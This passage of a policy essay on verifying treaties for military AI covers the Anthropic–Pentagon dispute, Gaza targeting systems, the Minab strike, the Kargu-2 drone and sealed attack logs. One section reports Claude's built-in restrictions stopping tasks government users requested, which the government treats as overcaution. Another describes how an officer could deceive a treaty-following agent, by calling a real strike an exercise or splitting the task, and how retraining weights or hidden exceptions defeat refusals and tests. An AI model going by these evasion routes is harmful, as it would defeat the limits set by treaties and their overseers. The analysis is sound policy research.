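The government held that the state decides which military uses are lawful and that suppliers shouldn't add their own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operational decisions. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to a red line. Fox News reported that the department's spokesman denied it wanted either banned use, saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement.

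The appeals court largely accepted the government's view. According to Stanciuc, the majority held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks, and noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The California court examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

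Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Amodei's argument about purchased data also suggests that "lawful" may be too weak a limit, since a practice can be legal only because legislators have not yet dealt with it. OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard and tried to strengthen it with extra clauses and technical safeguards.

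The government reasonably argues that an army can't ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a battle. But "any lawful use" would be a very poor rule for a treaty, because the state under inspection would decide what the rule meant, possibly in secret legal opinions, and could change what it allowed by changing its own law.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another approach is to build compliance into the model so that nobody has to monitor its use. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes this for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks without further detailed instructions. A treaty-following agent would obey its users unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. States would negotiate the treaty and configure their agents to follow it. The agents would interpret it under the ordinary international rules for reading treaties,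 or under special rules backed by an arbitration body. Under the paper's preferred approach, each state would be legally responsible for what its agents do.

The main attraction is that a state could make a credible commitment without showing its rivals every request made to the model. The rivals would need to examine the model and check that the state was using it, which might expose fewer secrets. The paper calls this commitment potentially "verifiable and self-executing", provided that states can overcome the remaining technical, political and legal obstacles.

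Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every target. An officer tells an AI agent that follows the treaty to pick 50 vehicles from drone footage and send their coordinates straight to the launchers. The agent should refuse to send the coordinates until a person has approved each target.

This works only if the officer is honest with the agent. The officer could claim it was an exercise with dummy launchers, or could ask the agent only to score the vehicles and then use ordinary software to send the top 50 to the launchers. Developers could train agents to refuse when in doubt, but then the agents would also refuse real exercises, and few armies would accept that.

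A model's refusals also limit a state only if the state doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and a state that builds its own military models has their weights. A supplier may also provide a version that refuses less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

Finally, other states would need proof of which model was running. The fingerprints and signed records proposed for declared data centres might provide that proof, but armies are unlikely to open classified servers to a rival's inspectors. Proof about one server wouldn't show that the army had no unrestricted model on another. Even if inspectors could confirm which model was running, they would have to test whether it refused forbidden orders, and no set of tests could rule out a hidden exception. The tests could also show a rival how to make the model refuse orders in wartime.

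The Anthropic dispute gives some idea of how a military might react. Michael objected to depending on a "black box" that a hostile company controlled, and appeals judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A treaty would address the complaint about who sets the limits, because the government would have agreed to them itself, but not the complaint that nobody can fully predict when a model will refuse.

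### What a foreign government would lack

Anthropic had advantages that a foreign government would not. It had negotiated the terms, had clearance to support classified projects, and could refuse to sell. It could also sue, and its lawsuit made internal memos and emails public. Yet all this revealed far more about the negotiations than about how the military had used Claude.

Even a domestic supplier has less leverage if the customer can easily replace it. By the end of August, the Pentagon's AI portal offered ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Unlike a company, a treaty partner could threaten to stop complying too, but it would first need some evidence of a breach.

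The contracts' surveillance limits also cover only Americans, while a foreign government would worry most about its own people. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the department could have used Claude to sift through intercepted calls from a treaty partner's whole population without breaking the ban on mass surveillance.

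## AI-assisted choice of targets in Gaza

Anthropic supplied one of the models that the US military used but could not find out how the military chose its targets. Outsiders know more about Israel's targeting software in Gaza because officers who had used it talked to reporters.

Their accounts centre on two systems. Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommended buildings to bomb. No treaty restricted either system. A plausible ban might have prohibited AI from selecting people as targets, or only required a person to approve every target. Whether Israel complied would have depended heavily on which wording was used.

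### From data to a list of targets

Both are decision-support systems, software that recommends targets to a person who formally decides. The fullest description of Lavender is in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), another joint investigation with Local Call. The army gave the program surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The program identified features shared by known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for them in everyone else's data, and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a man marked as a target came home, and an officer could then approve a strike.

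Some of the features may have been ordinary. Yossi Sariel, the commander behind Unit 8200's Azure project, described a similar machine in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of suspicious features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive unlabeled learning, in which developers label some suspected militants and leave everyone else unlabeled. The training data therefore include no confirmed civilians, which makes the program's false alarms harder to measure.

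The accuracy of the list also depends on the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above a threshold of 80 and 90% of them are militants. If officers lower the threshold to 70, they might add 10,000 people, of whom half are militants. The list would then be only 77% accurate, although nobody had changed the software. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets.

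A limit on computing power would not stop a program like Lavender. If it performed a million operations per resident, scoring everyone in Gaza would take 2.3 trillion operations, which a laptop could do in less than a minute. Preparing the data, for example by transcribing calls, takes far more computing power. Lavender also seems to have been a specialised program, so a treaty limited to general-purpose models might not cover it.

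### What the officers said and what the army denied

The Israeli army has publicly discussed the Gospel, its AI tool for producing targets. Human Rights Watch found a 2020 article on the army's website that describes such a tool and a 2023 article that names it. On 2 November 2023 the army's spokesman said that the Gospel helped to produce targets "at a fast pace". *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine later that month, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said that target files stated how many civilians a strike on a home would probably kill. One said that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

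The Lavender report followed in April 2024 and relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. Four of them said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found it was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers use the lists without checking why the program had picked someone. B. spent about 20 seconds confirming that a suspected junior militant was a man. At that speed, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

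A 10% error rate would mean very roughly 3,700 wrong names. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone could put the number anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. The list also grew and shrank as officers changed the threshold. One source said the training data included civil defence workers, so some of the "correct" names may have been people others would call civilians.

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in 2021. The IDF may regard the score as one more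 entry in a database.

The officers and the army agree that a person approved the targets, but disagree about what that person did before approving them. On either account, the army would have complied with a rule that only required human approval. If the rule required a real examination, compliance would depend on what the person did in those 20 seconds.

Later evidence has not settled this. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and matched the army's positions in mid-November 2023. But it concerned population movements and expected civilian harm, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army had used any of its targeting tools. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in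 Gaza* that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them. In November 2025, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues still wrote in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that Lavender and the Gospel enabled "high-precision targeting", almost the opposite of what the officers described. No official inquiry appears to have published the systems' records.

### Tracing a strike back to its source

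Investigators who reach a destroyed house in Gaza City may not be able to tell from the damage whether software chose it. An analyst might have picked the house after reading an intercepted message, or Lavender might have given its owner a score of 83. The army could send the same aircraft with the same bomb in both cases. If a militant had given his phone to his brother, an analyst and a program could also both choose the brother's home by mistake.

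The investigators would have to work backwards through five kinds of record.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | What outsiders have obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crater and munition fragments | The type of weapon, and often whose it was | Residents and anyone who reaches the site | Often a good deal, sometimes within days |
| Target file | Whom the army meant to hit, and how many civilians it expected to kill | The army | Officers' descriptions, but apparently no public copy |
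| Recommendation | Whether software proposed the target, and with what score | The army | General descriptions only |
| Model version and threshold | Why the score was high enough that day | The army's data scientists | Lecture slides about the design |
| Reviewer's action | What the officer looked at, and for how long | The army's computers, if they log it | Officers' memories |

Outsiders can normally collect only the first of these without help from inside the army. The model version matters because the same man may get a different score after the army retrains the program or adds new data. Rerunning the software a year later would prove little unless the army had saved the data, the model and the threshold from that day.

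An army could give a treaty body cryptographic commitments to its targeting logs every day, as in the designs for data centres, and reveal individual records after a disputed strike. The army could still leave some targets out of the logs. Few armies would agree even to this arrangement, since a target file can reveal their informants.

### Pace, casualties and purchases as indirect evidence

Without these records, outsiders have looked for signs of AI in what they can observe. +972 Magazine compared the number of targets Israel struck in successive operations in Gaza.

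| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources said that the air force ran out of worthwhile targets in 2014 and 2021, when it was striking 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 it kept striking targets at more than twice that pace, and +972 Magazine suggests that the Gospel may explain why. Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, said that its AI-assisted "machine" produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had sometimes found only 50 in a year.

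But the army had also changed what counted as a target. Sources said that in earlier wars it marked only senior militants to be killed at home, and that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 it marked every member of Hamas's military wing. Nearly half of the targets in the first five days were high-rises and public buildings that the army bombed to put pressure on Hamas, and such buildings are easy to find without AI. A large staff could also match the pace without AI. If an analyst needs 20 hours to prepare a file and works 10 hours a day, 860 analysts can produce 430 files a day. The army's targeting division already had hundreds of people.

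Patterns of civilian deaths are no easier to interpret. By 11 November 2023, according to UN data, 312 families in Gaza had lost 10 or more members, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war. This fits the officers' account that the army bombed suspected militants at home. However, the officers attribute much of the harm to human decisions, such as using unguided bombs and accepting 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army blames Hamas for operating among civilians. Errors typical of the software, such as many strikes on people who had acquired a militant's old phone, would be better evidence. To recognise that pattern, outsiders would have to know whom the army had meant to kill in each house, and for that they would need the target files.

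Procurement records show an army's capabilities but seldom how it used them. The leaked Microsoft documents revealed storage and AI services that could have supported targeting, translation or ordinary office work. Outsiders may find little about Lavender in purchase records, because a military data science team trained it.

### A school in Iran

American officials were much more open about AI in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They said that Palantir's Maven Smart System helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The software combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a primary school in the town of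 Minab, where Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children.

Outsiders soon learned a good deal about the weapon. Within a week of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided munitions had hit the site, which made a stray missile unlikely. Experts said that a video appeared to show an American Tomahawk, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*. On 11 March, 11 days after the strike, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. According to Human Rights Watch's account of that report, officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence.

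Linking the strike to software has taken much longer. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed human analysts. They said the compound was probably on a target list the United States had built over decades, and that the analysts had missed the school inside it. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

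Bloomberg reported on the internal review in September, nearly seven months after the strike. According to Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), Bloomberg attributed the strike to old intelligence, late satellite images and too much trust in AI. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site based on records that still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

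These accounts are mostly compatible. Analysts may have left a stale entry in the database, Maven may have put it on the first day's list, and an officer may have approved it. If so, the strike would have broken a rule against AI proposing targets but complied with a rule requiring human involvement, like the one on military AI that Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to in November 2026. To judge compliance with the stricter rule, a foreign government would have to decide whether to believe Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

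The stricter rule could also hinder useful checks. After the strike, US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares old and new satellite images might detect a newly built school or propose a new target. Negotiators who wanted to allow only the first use would again have to write a rule about purpose.

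In Gaza, officers described the targeting routine in detail, but outsiders can't connect it to most individual strikes. In Iran, the government admitted using the system and reporters investigated one strike in depth, but their sources emphasised different causes. It seems that no log of even a single recommendation has been made public from either war.

### Insiders as a source

Nearly everything the public knows about how officers used these systems came from insiders. Satellites could not have revealed the 20-second check, the 90% accuracy figure or the days when the army lowered the threshold. But this evidence came late. The Lavender report appeared nearly three years after Unit 8200 first used such a tool, and more than five months after the army reportedly approved the lists for general use. By then, sources said, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk, partly because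 of American pressure.

The officers were anonymous, and their accounts of the timing differ. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war, and that the number of people it tracked grew a few weeks later. People who worked in different rooms at different times might well remember events differently, so the conflict doesn't suggest that anyone invented the story, but the dates remain uncertain. Sariel's book and the 2023 lecture support the description of how the software worked, while the claims about how carelessly officers used it depend much more on the anonymous officers' testimony.

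B. is a fairly credible witness because his account doesn't favor one side. He said he agreed to the interview partly because he thought the killing would endanger Israelis in the long run, but he defended the statistical approach and said he trusted it more than he would trust a grieving soldier.

A treaty body can't schedule disclosures by officers the way it can schedule inspections. Two of the six officers said that the army had drafted them immediately after the Hamas attack. An army that wanted to keep such a system secret could instead restrict it to a small group of career staff. Protected channels like those proposed for data-centre workers might help, though an officer who described live targeting to foreign inspectors would risk prosecution in most countries. If nobody came forward for a year, the treaty body would not know whether the army was complying or its officers were keeping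 quiet.

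## Autonomous weapons: a drone in Libya and the talks in Geneva

In Gaza, a person at least formally approved each target, and some of those people later told reporters how they did it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, so there may be no such witness. If the weapon is a drone that explodes on impact, it also destroys its own records.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an army has used an autonomous weapon comes from the United Nations (2021) panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In 2020, forces loyal to the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove the troops of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned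 company STM, circles over an area, then flies into its target and explodes. According to the panel, these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

The passage set off a debate about killer robots, but it says less than it seems to. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy, and the government's side was also flying larger Turkish combat drones. Even if a weapon could attack without a data link, it may still have had one. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not specify whether anyone died. The date is also vague. Al-Monitor put the drone's likely use in March 2020, but the panel wrote only that the attacks followed an offensive announced on 27 March, and its list of arms transfers gives 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2.

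One footnote gives the sources for the panel's whole account of how the fighting changed. They include confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The footnote doesn't connect any of them to the sentence about programming.

The panel's job was to find breaches of the embargo, so it had to show only that the drone had reached Libya and who had sent it, not how the drone chose its targets. It held Turkey responsible for the transfer, although Turkey gave it no detailed answers about arms supplies.

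STM's statements also leave the question open. The Independent reported that the company had described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. KPBS (2021) reported that a person could also operate the drone manually. After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. These statements could all be true if the software finds and follows a target but waits for a person's order to attack. The company may also have exaggerated in its marketing, or its denial may have been false.

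Fragments of a Kargu-2 would probably not have shown whether it had attacked on its own, because the drone uses the same hardware whether or not a person is in control. By contrast, after an air strike on Tripoli's military academy in January 2020, Libyan military engineers identified a Chinese Blue Arrow 7 missile from its fragments. That missile follows a laser, so knowing its type also helped explain how it had found its target. To show that a Kargu-2 had attacked on its own, investigators would have needed its settings that day, the records from its control station or an honest account from its crew. The Libyan forces or their Turkish advisers would have held all of these. An intercepted radio command could have shown that a person was involved, but the absence of one would have proved little.

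### What a recovered drone can show

Altmann, a physicist who has worked on arms control since 1985, writes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armies may also have used early autonomous weapons in Ukraine in 2023. Drones that crash or fail to explode there can give the other side much better evidence than burnt fragments. This is unusual, because the accused state normally controls the best evidence of how it uses AI.

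Examiners could check whether a drone has a camera, a chip fast enough to recognise vehicles, and a radio. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) argues that it is reasonable to infer that a machine with neither a cockpit nor a communications link is meant to operate autonomously. But a machine with a link may still be able to operate autonomously. Examiners also have to look for more than an antenna, because some pilots steer drones through a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam.

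If the memory survives and the examiners can read it, they might find software that recognises and follows a tank, but that wouldn't show whether a person or the drone chose the tank. A pilot might mark it on a screen and let the drone fly the last few hundred metres alone in case jamming cuts the link. Or the drone might search a field and pick the tank itself. Much of the software could be the same in both cases, and only a log of the flight would distinguish them. The drone that examiners can study is one that failed, and the next batch may carry different software. Other governments would also have to trust the army that recovered it, which has a motive to accuse its enemy.

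### The talks in Geneva

Since 2014, states have regularly held expert discussions on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. By April 2024, according to Altmann, more than 100 states wanted a legally binding agreement and 10 opposed one. Because decisions require consensus, those 10 could block negotiations. The talks had produced only non-binding guidelines, from 2019.

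In November 2023 the treaty's members gave an expert group the more ambitious task of formulating elements of a possible agreement and reporting to the 2026 review conference in Geneva. They left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Verification has played a surprisingly small part in this debate. Altmann contrasts this with earlier arms control, where doubts about verification could decide whether a treaty survived. Such doubts were a major issue when the US Senate debated and rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Altmann adds that governments unwilling to oppose arms control openly have sometimes used these doubts as a pretext.

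In Geneva, states have mostly discussed checking themselves. Harack and colleagues describe a trend towards indirect verification, in which each state sets up its own system to follow its own interpretation of the rules, and other states see very little of that system. The main example is the national weapons review, in which a government's lawyers examine a new weapon before the army adopts it and decide whether international law would prohibit its use. A foreign government might learn that a review had taken place, but not what the lawyers saw. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) told states in 2019 that national reviews alone were not sufficient and that states should regulate autonomous weapons.

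The experts will also have to define human control precisely enough for somebody to check it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, found that a US military directive lacked this precision. It let a "semi-autonomous" weapon suggest targets as long as a human operator "selected" them, but did not make clear whether the operator had to move a cursor onto a target or could simply say "Go" when the machine had found one. Gubrud and Altmann would set a much stricter rule, requiring the commander to be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if the information was not good enough.

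### Software that changes after the inspection

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify. Inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and missile mounts under the wings. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann thinks they will not give them up any time soon. A realistic rule would therefore allow remotely controlled drones and forbid autonomous ones, but the same aircraft can be either. Gubrud and Altmann warned that converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software.

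Inspectors could try to read the drone's software, but most armies would consider this far too intrusive, and a programmer could hide the forbidden function in code that is hard to understand. Even a perfect inspection would establish only what the drone contained that day, because a state can change the software afterwards. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

Suppose inspectors visit a base with 3,000 drones and correctly conclude that none can attack without a pilot. After they leave, ten technicians install software that lets the drones attack on their own, each working on one drone at a time. If each drone takes a minute, they finish in five hours. (These figures are invented.) The drones look the same as before, and the technicians can restore the old software before the next visit. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union verified the destruction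 of missiles, which neither country could rebuild within hours.

Banning updates would solve this, but armies change their software often, for example to correct mistakes or respond to a new type of jamming. A drone that couldn't receive updates might soon be useless.

### Four ways to check a weapon

Harack and colleagues examine four ways for a state to show that its weapons comply, and find serious problems with each.

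The state could show that the AI has no access to the firing function. It would give a neutral inspector the hardware design and perhaps demonstrate on a real weapon that the computer can fly the drone but can't release the bomb. Somebody would also have to confirm that every other drone of that type was built the same way. Engineers could still rewire a drone later, although a repeat inspection, a whistleblower or a captured drone might reveal the change. A state could also leave the drone unmodified and have a computer at headquarters send the order to fire. The drone would pass inspection, but it would have to stay in contact with headquarters, which limits its range and makes it vulnerable to jamming.

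Another option is to show that the hardware lacks the computing power, memory, internal data speed or electricity for full autonomy. This would reduce the problem of updates, since new software can't add a faster chip. But a simple autonomous weapon may need very little computing power. For example, a program that used 5 billion operations to search one video frame for vehicles, and checked 10 frames a second, would need 5 × 10^10 operations per second. That is about one twenty-thousandth of an H100's top speed and within reach of the chips in many phones. A limit low enough to prevent such a program from running might also rule out useful functions such as steering around obstacles, and it would have to fall as programmers made their software more efficient.

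Harack and colleagues think both methods are technically possible but doubt that states would tolerate them. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. Inspectors might avoid this risk with methods that confirm one fact about a weapon and hide everything else, as researchers have proposed for nuclear warheads. Such methods are still speculative for AI-enabled weapons.

The state could instead submit its AI model for testing and then prove that the approved model is the one inside the weapon. In the least speculative version, both sides would watch the state load the model in a secure facility. The weapon would encrypt the model with a key unique to its own hardware, and the inspectors would record the fingerprint of the encrypted file. They could later check the fingerprint on the same weapon, and perhaps even on its wreckage, without being able to read the model.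 Other versions would use chips that run only licensed models, or would bind a model to one device so that neither would work without the other. Binding would rule out updates.

Nobody is known to have built the hardware or facilities this method would need. Harack and colleagues think several years of focused work might produce them, but call that a very rough estimate. The method would also depend on testing the model properly, and a drone that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave differently in battle.

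The remaining approach is to check how the state uses the weapon. A chip could enforce simple rules by shutting the weapon down if somebody broke them, much as civilian GPS receivers stop working at the speeds and altitudes of a ballistic missile. But the checks would use computing power, the state could study them to evade them, and no army wants a weapon that might switch itself off in combat.

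A chip could also keep a log for neutral analysts to examine later. Harack and colleagues regard proof of compliant use as the hardest of the four, because somebody has to either turn the laws of war into tests that a computer can apply or let people see the records, and those people would learn about the army's methods and equipment. But logging needs no speculative hardware, only some changes to how armies handle data they may already collect. This makes it the most practical of the four for a rule about human control, since a log can show whether anyone gave the order. It also largely avoids the update problem, because it concerns what the weapon did rather than what software it contained on the day of an inspection.

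### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann worked out a version of this in 2013. They started from the view that inspectors can't verify that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, but may be able to verify afterwards that a person ordered a particular attack.

Suppose an operator attacks a truck at 14:03. The control station saves the video the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also saves codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps from physical keys that each must carry for the weapon to fire. The army keeps this record. A sealed device on the console computes a cryptographic commitment to the record, as in the designs for data centres, and stores this short code with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a glass box because both sides know exactly how it works.

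The console sends the code to another glass box on the drone, which records when the weapon fired. If the order came at 14:03:07, a missile launched at 14:03:09 is consistent with a human decision, but one launched at 14:03:05 is not. The code in the drone's box also shows that the drone was in contact with that console.

Inspectors from a treaty organisation would regularly collect the codes and check that the boxes were working. The organisation could ask for the full record of an attack and compare it with the code. Altmann suggests picking attacks at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control. The army might hand over the records months later, when they no longer mattered to the fighting, though probably not much more than a year after the attack.

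Altmann expects the cost to be negligible, since armies already record remotely controlled attacks. A rough calculation supports this. Three two-minute videos for each attack, at 5 megabits per second, take up about 225 megabytes. An army that carried out 500 attacks a day would collect about 41 terabytes a year, which fits on three large hard drives. Harack and colleagues worry that storage could be impractical in a different case, where weapons that may operate for months or years keep full logs on board.

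Sealed records would also help establish what a person did before approving a target, which the Gaza evidence left unclear. If the video showed an operator approving 40 targets in two minutes without moving the cursor, the treaty organisation could judge for itself whether the operator had exercised control. It would still struggle to judge this if a second program had chosen the targets before they reached the screen, as decision-support systems do.

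### Where the records could fail

The plan works less well for weapons like the Kargu-2, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box. Altmann would have such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would compute both codes. But then all the evidence would come from equipment the army controls, with no separate record from the drone to compare it with. If jamming cut the link, an honest army would have a gap in its records that looked like a violation. Altmann lists rules for self-destructing weapons and a systematic study of cheating among the work still to be done.

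The simplest way to cheat would be to use weapons that have no glass box. The treaty would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but small drones are easy to build and hide. Investigators might then look for an attack with no matching code, but this would be slow in a busy war. At 500 attacks a day, spread evenly around the clock, an average of about 3.5 would fall in any ten-minute window. If witnesses could time an explosion only to within ten minutes, there would be a 97% chance that at least one unrelated code fitted. The organisation would have to open every record from that window to find that none showed the attack, and the army would have to reveal several legitimate operations. Even then, the army could claim that somebody else's drone was responsible.

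Harack and colleagues ask whether the data an army stores in its own facilities is the true data from the weapon. A commitment proves that nobody changed a record after sealing it, but not that the record was true when it was sealed. An army might, for instance, let software choose the target and film a soldier pressing the button as if the soldier had chosen it.

They also refer readers to iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019) for further difficulties in demonstrating human control and for concerns about plans that delay disclosure. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The paper is meant to inform policymakers about challenges and possible solutions, and does not propose a verification regime of its own. Delay is a weakness because a state that fears a sudden attack by autonomous swarms gains little from learning a year later that its enemy broke the rules. Delay may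 be more acceptable if the purpose is to deter war crimes or establish a legal norm, and Harack and colleagues think even checks made years afterwards could help with both.

In 2024 Altmann defended the basic plan, saying it could check compliance with adequate certainty. He argued that real-time monitoring would give enemies useful information and interfere with military operations, so the checks would have to be delayed for states to agree to them. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will. That seems too optimistic about the technology, since he also calls for the glass boxes to be developed and tested. But he is probably right that states would need a strong wish to prove their compliance. The Turkish government would not even give the UN panel detailed answers about shipments, and video from inside a control station is much more sensitive.

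### Whether an unverified rule is worth having

States regularly respect some weapons bans that have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons could work partly in the same way. Each state would make violations a crime and require soldiers to refuse and report them. Large programmes to develop and test the weapons would be hard to hide, especially once everybody involved knew they were illegal. Independent groups could also collect evidence, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does for the treaties on those weapons.

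The comparison has limits. Victims' injuries can reveal a breach of any of those three bans, but an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one. Armies also have more to gain from autonomy. Altmann expects speed to be its strongest attraction, because a machine can react in a fraction of a second while a remote operator may need seconds or minutes. That difference could decide which of two equally capable armies fires first.

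For this reason Gubrud and Altmann want strong compliance measures as well as a norm. In 2024 Altmann argued against relying on trust, because a state that secretly kept the weapons could fatally attack a more honest one, and fear of this would tempt even honest states to cheat. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

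Both sides may be right about different weapons. An unverified rule seems unlikely to stop a major power from preparing a secret autonomous mode for a war it fears losing. It could do more to discourage governments from using such weapons openly against people, and companies from selling them for that purpose. STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously even though no treaty banned such strikes, which suggests that the stigma already has some effect. It may also have led other manufacturers to describe their weapons more vaguely in brochures.

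## Police surveillance in Xinjiang and human rights investigations

Human rights investigators worked out how police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick people for arrest. Such software leaves no evidence at the scene, much as a drone that explodes on its target destroys most of the evidence of how it chose that target. The investigators drew instead on leaked files, prisoners and the relatives who looked for them, and officials from among the many thousands who worked through the software's lists.

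The platform collected data about Xinjiang's residents and sent officials the names of people to investigate. Officials then detained many of them in camps that the government called vocational training centres. Most of the detainees were Uyghurs or members of other mostly Muslim minorities. No treaty restricted the software, although human rights law prohibits arbitrary detention whatever tools the police use.

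### What the police app revealed

The authorities did not hide the project at first. In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, told a press conference that it had won a contract for a program to predict terrorism from citizens' everyday behaviour. From August 2016 Xinjiang's police posted procurement notices for the platform. The first public report on it, Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018), combined these notices with official social media posts and interviews. The notices showed what data the police wanted, including images from cameras with face recognition and the identifying codes of nearby phones. Because the notices did not show how the police used the data, Human Rights Watch relied largely on two people who had watched the platform generate lists of residents for police to round up.

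Officers reported to the platform through a mobile app. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the organisation obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The copy was almost certainly genuine, because its digital certificate matched that of another app from the same developer and a person who knew the real app recognised the screens.

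The code listed what officers had to record about people, down to their height and the colour of their car. It also showed what the platform treated as suspicious, such as using a phone registered to somebody else, using more electricity than normal, or having any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. Officers used one menu to select where they had collected the information, and "political education camps" was an option. That version dated from November 2017, nearly a year before the government acknowledged that the camps existed.

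Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers. It could see the questions and menus but not any residents' records, and the central system remained "largely a black box".

It is unclear whether the platform used AI. Much of it seemed to run on if-then rules. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, officers had to investigate the driver. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system went beyond such rules. However, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which later obtained classified files about the platform, describes it as using AI to select people for detention.

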